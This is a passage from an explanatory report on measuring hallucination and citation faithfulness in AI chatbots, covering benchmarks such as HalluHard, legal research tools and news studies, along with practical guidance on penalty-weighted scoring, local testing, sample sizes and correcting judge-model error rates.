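With search, both models gave far fewer bad citations. Among claims with a correct citation, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus. As a share of all claims, these unsupported claims halved for Opus but barely changed for GPT-5.2. This second measure slightly understates GPT-5.2's improvement, because search also gave it more correct citations.

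Fan and colleagues point out that models often can't open the PDFs that a search finds. They also noticed that GPT cited more research papers and Claude more encyclopaedic pages, which probably explains some of the gap. Of every hundred claims Opus makes, 30 are bad, and someone who only checks that the citations are real would catch about 7 of them.

Models make errors in conversations that single-question benchmarks can't detect. In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose in later answers, partly because models repeated earlier mistakes. On research questions, models repeated between 3% and 20% of the wrong citations from their first answers. In programming, the rates fell, apparently because the follow-up questions were narrower.

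On legal questions without search, more reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, while Opus stayed near 45% at every level. Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models were more likely to abstain if a paper or artwork did not exist than if it was real but little known. The researchers suspect that a model has just enough information about an obscure item to prompt a guess.

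To test the judge, two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling more than 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge matched their agreed labels on 97.0% of citations and 87.9% of decisions about support. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. The test was small and covered only one subject, so the judge's accuracy in law and medicine is less certain.

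The judge does not check whether a claim is true. A model passes if it accurately reports an outdated guideline and fails if it attaches the wrong paper to a true statement. HalluHard therefore misses errors that a model repeats from its source, and its 30% hallucination rate includes an unknown share of true claims.

### Legal research tools

False sources are especially dangerous in law, because an overruled judgment stays in the database and still supports the old rule. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and Surani (2024) tested three commercial tools that search legal databases before answering: LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI, and Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations.

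The researchers registered their design in advance, asked more than 200 questions, and graded the answers by hand for correctness and support. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it, so the definition covers all four failures. In one answer, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws from a 1992 Supreme Court decision that the court overruled in 2022. The decision is real and sets out that test, so the answer would have passed a faithfulness check.

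Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's tool on 33%. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model. Lexis+ AI was more reliable than Ask Practical Law AI despite their similar hallucination rates. It answered 65% of the questions accurately, while more than 60% of Ask Practical Law AI's answers were incomplete, meaning that the tool declined to answer or gave no supporting source. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated about 21% of the time (17 out of 82) and Ask Practical Law AI more than 40% of the time (17 out of fewer than 40).

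These figures are for 2024 products, so they are a poor guide to which one a law firm should buy now. But they show that a search tool and a specialist database did not remove the problem, although some sellers had suggested they would.

### News questions put to four assistants

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. The broadcasters' journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of fact from opinion, and added slant.

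They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The assistants differed far more in sourcing than in accuracy.

| Assistant | Significant accuracy issue | Significant sourcing issue | Any significant issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 18 to 22 | 15 | 30 |
| ChatGPT | 18 to 22 | 24 | 36 |
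| Copilot | 18 to 22 | 15 | 37 |
| Gemini | 18 to 22 | 72 | 76 |

The four assistants would have scored about the same on a test of accuracy alone. The sourcing category behind Gemini's 72% also covers answers without sources, so the figure is not a rate of unfaithful claims. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42% of its answers.

The journalists found examples of each kind of citation failure:

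- ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all gave the Norwegian broadcaster NRK plausible links to pages that did not exist.
- Perplexity wrote that the German news programme *Tagesschau* described Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the cited page did not say so.
- Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. The article may have been right when the BBC published it, but the claim was nearly 20 years out of date.
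- Gemini credited CBC News with the point that climate change had made the Los Angeles fires more likely, but linked to NPR. Climate researchers had indeed reported this, so the mistake was in the citation.

The wording of the questions may have caused some of the sourcing errors. Each question began with a request such as "Use CBC News sources where possible", which ordinary users rarely add. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini sometimes responded by naming the broadcaster without using its reporting. The graders also had a stake in the outcome because they were judging how assistants treated their own employers' work, and one participant, CBC/Radio-Canada, is suing OpenAI over copyright.

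On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in about six months. The earlier round used paid versions of three of the assistants and slightly different methods, so the drop is only a rough measure of progress.

### Search errors and reading errors

When a chatbot with search gives a wrong answer, the search may have missed the right page or the model may have misread it. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026) tries to separate these two causes. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports. The questions came from six regional BBC services, five of them not in English.

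The chatbots got 12% of the answers wrong (1,497 of 12,600). Three language models sorted these errors by cause. In 38.8% of the errors, the search had found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7%, the chatbot had answered from a different source on the same topic. When a chatbot found the right source, it almost always gave the right answer.

One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, but a chatbot found the widely quoted figure of 10% to 12% on an English industry site and answered 10%. That answer may have been faithful to its source, and the grading can't show which source was correct. Such substitutions of another source for the BBC's article help explain why accuracy was only 79% in Hindi, compared with 89% to 91% for the other services.

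HalluHard reports that models are much worse at using what they find, but it sets a harder task. Writing several claims that a scientific paper fully supports is harder than choosing one figure from five options. Even on the news questions, accuracy dropped by 16 to 17 points when the researchers removed the options.

The chatbots also did much worse when a question contained a small false detail. All four models in this test scored at least 88% on the ordinary versions, but GPT-5 answered only 19% of the altered versions correctly and Grok 4 answered 70%. Gemini 3 Pro flagged the false detail in 80% of the questions but answered only 55% correctly, so noticing the detail did not always lead to a correct answer.

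A chatbot's search results also depend on legal agreements. The BBC restricts automated copying of its pages, so a company that respects the restriction is at a disadvantage on questions drawn from BBC articles. A business that connects one of these models to its own documents could see very different results, because the restriction would not apply.

### Answers that change from day to day

Most studies test each question only once or a few times, so they can't show whether a chatbot's answers change from day to day. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency (including the quality of citations),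 timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Either error could come from a real source, such as an old government page or a page that covers only England. The chatbots also credited sources inconsistently, and in a handful of cases they clearly gave inconsistent answers. Because the benchmark has only 22 questions, it is better for finding such weaknesses than for ranking chatbots with similar results.

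An earlier trial by Full Fact shows how new search results can change an answer. Staff asked models about false online claims shortly before publishing fact checks on them, and again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in five months, a count rather than an error rate. A Gemini model claimed that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Several models corrected earlier mistakes once the fact checks were online. Grok corrected a claim about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly denied that he was mayor of New York.

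OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service. Google made a similar objection, added that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that its public website consistently debunked the same claims. These objections matter when judging the current apps. But Google's retest is weaker evidence about breaking news, because Google ran it after Full Fact contacted the company, when many of the fact checks were probably already online.

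Error rates also depend on what counts as an error. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of questions about voting in the US, found fault with 29% of the answers to its general questions in English. More than half of those were incomplete or unclear. The 29% excludes another 16% of the answers, which were accurate but left out something useful to a voter, such as a key deadline. ISD judged that 12% of all the answers could seriously mislead a voter.

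None of these rates shows whether people would have been better informed without a chatbot. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by NPR and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Chatbots mostly debunked the false stories and did better than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured what people believed before and after they researched political issues. Their knowledge improved by almost the same amount whether they used a chatbot or an ordinary internet search.

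## Choosing a model for question answering, summarisation or instruction-following

The score to consult depends on what the output has to agree with. A closed-book answer has to agree with facts about the world, a summary with its source, and a formatted reply with the user's instructions. The table gives a starting point for five common tasks.

| Task | Reference | Consult first | Consult second | Usual mistake |
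|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book questions | The world | Net score, with a penalty that fits the task | Wrong answers as a share of all questions | Choosing by accuracy alone, which gives no credit for abstaining |
| Questions over supplied documents | The documents | Share of answers that the documents fully support, as in FACTS Grounding | Abstention when the documents lack the answer | Choosing the model that knows the most |
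| Questions with search | The cited pages and the world | Share of cited claims that fail, as in HalluHard | Correct final answers, as in FACTS Search | Treating a working link as proof |
| Summarisation | The source | Hallucination rate for summaries, read with the answer rate | Share of the main points included | Ignoring the length of the summaries |
| Tasks with many explicit constraints | The instructions | Share of responses that meet every constraint | Support by the source, if there is one | Taking a well-formatted answer for an accurate one |

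Many products fall into more than one row. A tool that summarises a contract in five bullet points has to be faithful to the contract and follow the instruction to write five points, so its buyer needs scores from the last two rows.

### What "question answering" can mean

If a user asks when the Golden Gate Bridge opened and supplies no source, the model should answer 1937. If the user supplies a travel article that says 1936 and asks what date it gives, the model should answer 1936. If the model has a search tool, it should answer the first question with 1937 and cite a page that gives that date. A leaderboard for "question answering" may test any of these, so anyone comparing scores needs to know whether the models received documents or a search tool.

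When the user supplies the documents, the model needs much the same property as in summarisation, because both tasks require reporting a text without adding to or changing it. Tamber and colleagues used FaithJudge to score 12 models on four sets of grounded tasks. These are the numbers of hallucinated responses for four of the models.

| Model | FaithBench summaries (of 72) | RAGTruth news summaries (of 150) | Questions over passages (of 139) | Business descriptions (of 150) |
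|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21 | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28 | 22 | 13 | 19 |
| Phi-4 | 32 | 12 | 6 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 | 17 | 77 |

Across all 12 models, rank on the RAGTruth news summaries was a better guide to rank on the questions over passages (rank correlation 0.67) than to rank on the other set of summaries (0.29). These correlations are rough, because two or three errors can change a model's rank and a single judge model graded everything.

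The kind of source also matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Phi-4 have similar overall error rates, 16% and 17%, but Phi-4 made about half as many errors as Claude on news summaries and questions, and about twice as many on business descriptions written from structured data. Someone who wants to turn database records into text should look for a test that uses structured data.

A document may not contain the answer to a user's question, a problem that doesn't arise in summarisation. If a user asks for the length of the bridge's longest span, which the travel article doesn't give, a model that answers "4,200 feet" has used its parametric knowledge. That answer is true, but a model that answers this way will also give false answers about a company's private contracts, which it has never seen.

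Long professional documents are harder still. GDP.pdf, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages, with 1,275 grading criteria, according to Artificial Analysis. A response passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. The best score that Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October was 33%, for the model Muse Wonder Full. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. With about 13 criteria per task, a model that met each one 92% of the time would pass only about a third of the tasks if its failures were independent. The pass rate is the better guide if a single error would make the work unusable, and the per-criterion rate is better otherwise.

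A model that answers questions using search also has to recognise when it needs to look something up. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models with little knowledge may suit this work. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got only 16% of the AA-Omniscience questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, low for the time. But they point out that a model needs some knowledge to search well, since otherwise it may not understand an acronym in the question. In the FACTS results, Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on grounding but last on search, so a search product needs its own test, including a check of whether each cited page supports the claim.

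### Setting the penalty for closed-book questions

The penalty for a wrong answer should be the loss it causes divided by the gain from a right answer, both measured relative to abstaining. Suppose a helpline passes unanswered questions to its staff at a cost of £6 each. A right answer saves £6. A wrong answer also saves £6 but then costs £24 in complaints and corrections, for a net loss of £18. The penalty is 18/6 = 3, so the model should answer only when it is more than 75% confident.

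Readers can recalculate a published net score for any penalty λ. The share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score, so

score = accuracy − λ(accuracy − net score)

With a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon, which were nearly tied earlier, score about 2 and 42 respectively, but some of the figures used to calculate these scores are second-hand. The next table uses results that Artificial Analysis published for the original question set, in its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) and on an earlier version of its leaderboard.

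| Model | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Penalty 0 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67 | 24 | 67 | 55 | 43 | −5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 63 | 20 | 63 | 53 | 43 | 3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 50 | 46 | 42 | 26 |

Rounding in the published scores could move the last column by two or three points, but Argon would still lead. At a penalty of 3, Fable 5.1 scores below a model that never answers. A helpline with the costs above would lose money if it let Fable 5.1 answer questions this hard without checking the answers.

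Two models tie when the penalty equals the difference in their right answers divided by the difference in their wrong answers. For Fable 5.1 and Argon, that is (67 − 50)/(24 − 8), or about 1.1. The newer Fable 5.2 ties with Argon at a much higher penalty. On its results from Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard, given earlier, it scores 43 with a penalty of 3, about level with Argon. With a penalty of 5, Argon would lead by roughly 37 to 19. A buyer who chose Argon in September because a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good would now have little reason to prefer it to Fable 5.2 on this test.

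These calculations treat the models' behaviour as fixed, but a developer can tell a model to answer only above a certain confidence, and some models will follow that instruction better than others. AA-Omniscience also tests specialist knowledge, and a helpline's questions may be much easier. Every model would then make fewer errors, and the gaps between them could shrink.

Ranking models by a different column of the same leaderboard can affect the choice as much as changing the penalty. Claude Fable 5 came first for both accuracy and net score but 15th for hallucination rate, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* advises newsrooms to match the model to the task, because a reporter may prefer a model that admits it doesn't know to one that confidently makes something up. That preference supports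 a high penalty, while a student brainstorming essay topics could reasonably set it near zero.

### What a summary leaves out, and what the source gets wrong

Tamber and colleagues treat a summary's usefulness as separate from its faithfulness and don't score it, so a buyer has to measure it. The simplest way is to list the points a reader needs from each document, and to do so before seeing any summaries. For a contract, these might be the parties, the price, the notice period and the liability cap. A summary's coverage is the share of those points it includes.

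Differences in summary length can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose model A writes five claims per summary, with a 2% chance of error in each, and model B writes 15, with a 1% chance of error in each. If errors are independent, about 10% of A's summaries contain an error, compared with 14% of B's. B therefore ranks lower on a leaderboard that counts flawed summaries, although it has half the error rate per claim and gives the reader three times as many claims. Prompting both models to write summaries of the same length removes most of this problem, and reporting errors per claim alongside errors per summary accounts for the remaining difference in length.

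Some benchmarks combine support and coverage in one verdict. MLCR-AA, which uses long medical records, passes an answer only if at least two of three judge models find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record. As Artificial Analysis describes the rule, an answer can still pass if it adds claims, true or false, that the record doesn't address. Artificial Analysis's legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA, gives no credit for a task if the work contains a material hallucination, however many other criteria it meets. A combined verdict suits someone who needs finished work, but it doesn't show whether a failing model invented something or left something out, and those faults have different remedies.

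The buyer also has to decide whether the model should repeat errors in the source, correct them, or repeat them and flag them. Flagging suits most business documents, but a strict faithfulness judge will penalise it. The buyer can avoid this by asking the model for a summary and a separate list of suspected errors. The judge can then compare the summary with the source, and a person can check the list against outside evidence.

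You can test what a model does by default by changing one important fact in each of 30 documents and counting how often its summaries repeat the false version, silently correct it or flag it. The travel article with the wrong opening year could be one of the documents. Public hallucination rates can't replace this test, because they usually count silent corrections and invented facts as the same kind of error.

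### Instruction-following

IFEval, which researchers at Google released in 2023, has about 500 prompts with constraints that a program can check. A prompt might require at least 400 words, a certain keyword or output in a particular file format. The benchmark reports both the share of individual constraints a model meets and the share of prompts on which it meets all of them. The second share can be much lower, because a model that meets each of eight constraints 95% of the time, independently, will meet all eight only 66% of the time.

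IFBench, a later benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 58 less familiar constraints to test whether models can follow instructions unlike those they trained on. Artificial Analysis runs each of the benchmark's 294 prompts five times and checks the responses by rule. The company does not include IFBench in its general Intelligence Index, so a buyer who reads only the index won't see the result. With 294 prompts, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of up to five points either way, so many of the gaps between similar models fall within it.

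Neither benchmark measures whether a source supports the model's output. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the travel article in exactly two sentences, with the word "bridge" three times and no commas. A model replies, "The bridge is a famous bridge in San Francisco. The bridge opened in 1938." A rule-based checker would give this reply full marks because it meets all three constraints, even though 1938 is neither the real date nor the one in the article. The checker would fail a single faithful sentence with the article's date because the user asked for two sentences.

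Some researchers therefore want a third score. Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, separates instruction hallucinations, which resemble the instruction inconsistency described earlier, from factual and faithfulness ones. But the paper's experiments do little to support a third score. They use 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, none of which tests whether a model can follow many constraints. The paper's proposed composite score combines factual errors, coherence and fabricated claims, with no term for disobeyed instructions. Its correlation with an automatic measure of quality is 0.103, so it accounts for about 1% of the variation in that measure.

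The results described earlier are better evidence, because tuning made some models better at following instructions but worse at keeping to a supplied text. But the two properties overlap when the user's instruction is to use only the supplied document. An evaluator can avoid counting a failure to follow this instruction twice by recording it under support and keeping the instruction score for everything else, such as length, format and forbidden topics.

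Rule-based checks also don't cover many instructions that matter in practice. No simple program can decide whether a letter is polite or whether a reply avoids giving medical advice. Human readers or a judge model must assess these, and a judge model needs the same checks as one used to measure faithfulness.

### A test on one's own material

Public scores can reduce a long list of models to two or three. To choose among those, it helps to run them on the documents and questions that the product will handle:

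1. Draw typical requests at random from real use. Memorable failures are useful for debugging but give a misleading error rate.
2. Add unanswerable requests. For document questions, one can delete the paragraph that contains the answer, so that the question still looks reasonable.
3. Run every model on the same items, with the prompt, effort setting and provider that the product will use.
4. Hide the models' names and shuffle the responses, so that labellers don't know which model wrote which.
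5. Have two people label each response in two columns, *supported* and *true*, and settle their disagreements.

The people who write the prompts should develop them on documents that are not in the test. Otherwise the test will favour whichever model's prompt they spent the most time tuning.

Labellers should fill in the *supported* column before they look anything up, because people who know that a claim is true may more easily overlook that the source doesn't contain it. Asking them to mark the passage that supports each claim also helps, since annotators in earlier studies often missed unsupported details that sounded plausible. A response gets "no" in a column if any of its claims fails. Abstentions go in a separate tally.

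The invented results below, for 300 summaries by each of two models, show why both columns are necessary.

| Supported? | True? | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 250 | 262 |
| Yes | No | 20 | 30 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 2 |
| No | No | 10 | 6 |

Model A has 30 unsupported summaries and model B has eight, so B is the clear choice for summarising contracts. For advice to the public, the number of false summaries matters more. A has 30 and B has 36, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The table also shows that 30 of B's 36 false summaries repeated an error in a document, so better documents would prevent more of these errors than a better model would.

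Results for typical and unanswerable items should stay separate, because the overall error rate depends on the mix of the two. If a model errs on 4% of typical requests and 30% of unanswerable ones, and 10% of real requests are unanswerable, its overall error rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 30% = 6.6%. On a test where 30% of the items were unanswerable, the same model would have an error rate of 11.8%.

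The provider matters most for open-weight models, which many companies host. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), 24 of 103 hosted versions of six such models scored significantly lower than copies that Artificial Analysis ran itself. Hosts limit the length of outputs, compress models to save money and sometimes introduce bugs. The index covers tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness suffers, but the results are still a good reason to test the service one will pay for.

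### How many items the test needs

Small tests can detect large differences only. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and each runs on its own random sample, the number of items needed per model is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the stated size. For error rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) / 0.0009, or about 1,050.

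| True error rates | Items per model |
|---|---|
| 5% and 6% | About 8,150 |
| 5% and 8% | About 1,050 |
| 5% and 10% | About 430 |
| 10% and 20% | About 200 |
| 5% and 15% | About 140 |

Running both models on the same items usually reduces the number of items needed, because both tend to fail on the same hard items, and only items where one model fails and the other doesn't help show which is better. Suppose the error rates are 5% and 8%, and both models fail on the same 3% of items. One model then fails alone on 2% and the other on 5%, and about 610 items are enough to detect the difference. If the models' errors were unrelated, using the same items would not reduce the number. A pilot with 100 items will give a rough idea of how much the errors overlap.

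To predict how a model will handle new documents, testing it on more documents is better than running it repeatedly on the same ones, because repeated runs measure only how much its results vary on those documents. Repeated runs are useful for comparing hosts of one model on a fixed set of questions. When Artificial Analysis raised the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 in the long-document part of its endpoint index, the average 95% margin of error fell from 4.7 points to 2.6.

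A detection score can be unreliable when the sample contains few hallucinations. In HalluScan, one detection method scored 0.93 on the ARC-Challenge questions, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but only five of the 200 answers were hallucinations. A different answer in one of those five cases could have changed the score a great deal.

At five minutes per response, labelling 1,050 items from each of two models would take 175 hours. Many organisations will decide that a three-point difference isn't worth that much work, and they may well be right. If 200 items show no clear winner, they can sensibly choose on price and speed. Organisations that need to detect small differences can have a judge model label most of the responses, but they then need to correct the results for the judge's errors.

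### Correcting a judge's error rate

A judge's sensitivity is the share of bad responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good ones that it passes. Both come from comparing its verdicts with human labels. Solving the formula given earlier for a leaderboard's measured rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of a model's responses. The corrected rate is 0.07/0.75, or about 9.3%. To check this, take 1,000 responses, of which 93 are bad. The judge flags about 75 of those and about 45 of the 907 good ones, which makes 120, or 12%.

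When errors are rare, the corrected rate depends mainly on specificity, because most responses are good and even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. If the specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the corrected rate would be 6.8%, and if it were 0.97, the corrected rate would be 11.7%. A specificity estimated from 200 good responses has a margin of about three points either way, so the corrected rate is much less precise than its decimal place implies.

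The correction can also fail. On the clear cases in FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues' best judge had a sensitivity of 0.81 and a specificity of 0.87. Such a judge would flag 13% of a flawless model's output, so an observed rate of 12% would give a corrected rate below zero. A negative result means the estimates are too imprecise or don't fit the material. FaithBench uses unusually difficult articles, which is another reason to measure the judge's accuracy on local documents.

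Each model needs its own estimates of the judge's sensitivity and specificity, because a judge may flag one model's style more readily than another's. Suppose the judge flags 12% of model A's responses and 13% of model B's, with a sensitivity of 0.80 for both but a specificity of 0.95 for A and 0.92 for B. The corrected rates are 9.3% for A and 6.9% for B, so the order reverses.

A random sample of responses contains few bad ones from which to estimate the judge's sensitivity. If 9% of responses are bad, 200 labelled ones will include only about 18. It is more efficient to label separate random samples of the responses the judge flagged and those it passed. In the example above, people would find that about 62% of the flagged responses and about 2.1% of the others were bad. The true rate is then 0.12 × 62% + 0.88 × 2.1%, or about 9.3% again.

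Human labels can also improve the judge. When Tamber and colleagues gave o3-mini-high labelled examples of other models' errors on the same source, its balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4% on questions over passages, and from 75.1% to 85.1% on business descriptions. An organisation that keeps its test documents and labels could give them to the judge when a new model comes out. Adding judges helped less consistently. A majority vote of three models was more accurate than o3-mini-high on RAGTruth news summaries (88.0% against 84.9%) but less accurate on questions (83.8% against 85.4%).

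Very small models make poor judges. In HalluScan, where the models had 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, three of the six detection methods, including the judge model, gave correct answers slightly higher hallucination scores than wrong ones. No formula can correct for such a judge, because as sensitivity and specificity approach a total of 1, the denominator approaches zero and the verdicts lose all information about the true rate.

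### Whether public scores are too unstable or remote

A buyer might skip public leaderboards and go straight to a local test, partly because leaderboard scores change fast. GPT-6 Astra led the original version of AA-Omniscience with a net score of 44. When version 1.1 came out on 27 October, Artificial Analysis put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 48. Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67, so a shortlist made in September is already out of date.

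Even a single model's score can change a lot over time. Argon's hallucination rate was 15% in September and is 4% on the current leaderboard. The questions have changed since then, but the revision lowered net scores by only two points on average, with a median of 0.6. Google was still rolling Argon out to selected users in September, so it may also have changed the model. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

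Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the general Intelligence Index at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task. The index measures much more than factuality, but the gap shows that a leaderboard score can mislead a buyer who plans to use a cheaper setting than the one tested.

When a public benchmark differs from a company's own task, its error rates are less reliable than its rankings. In HalluScan, the same four small models hallucinated on 93% of the TruthfulQA questions and about 2.5% of those from ARC-Challenge. The rate on a company's own questions could fall anywhere between the two. A 5% error rate on a public benchmark therefore doesn't mean that one in 20 of a company's summaries will contain an error.

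But most of these problems affect small differences and absolute rates, which don't matter for a shortlist. Repeating AA-Omniscience ten times barely changed the scores of the models that Jackson and colleagues checked. On FACTS Grounding, o3 scored 34 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a company that needed summaries could safely have dropped o3 without testing it. The company could not have used the same scores to choose between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which were 0.3 points apart.

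It is reasonable to use public scores to exclude models that are far behind on the relevant property, and local results to choose among the rest. Public tests on similar material should count for more than general ones, so a law firm should give more weight to a legal benchmark that checks for hallucinations than to an overall index. Where no public test resembles the task, as with summaries in a less common language, the choice has to depend on local results alone.

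### Using different models for different tasks

Users can choose different models for different tasks. In October, six models led at least one of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index, and the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5, came first in only three. The case for using two models is stronger when one is better at factuality and the other at faithfulness.

Suppose 70% of a company's requests are questions over documents and 30% are closed-book questions, with these invented error rates:

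| | Document questions | Closed-book questions | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A only | 4% | 20% | 8.8% |
| Model B only | 10% | 5% | 8.5% |
| A for documents, B for closed-book | 4% | 5% | 4.3% |

Sending each kind of request to the model that handles it better halves the error rate. If software had to sort the requests and sent 10% of each kind to the wrong model, the rate would rise to about 5.2%, still well below that of either model alone. If the models differed by only one or two percentage points on each task, the gain would be too small to justify the extra work.

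Developers often don't need sorting software. If a product has a "summarise" button and a chat box, the user's choice between them identifies the task, and the developer can connect each one to a different model. Automatic sorting is harder and can reduce accuracy. HalluScan tested it with detectors, sending easy cases to a cheap method and harder ones to expensive methods. This cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 but lowered the detection score from 0.688 to 0.634.

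Each extra model also needs its own prompts, contract, privacy review and tests, and the company has to repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates its model. A small team may do better with one model that is good enough at both tasks, especially if the team can supply documents for most questions. Supplying documents turns closed-book questions into grounded ones, so faithfulness becomes the main concern and a second model is less useful.
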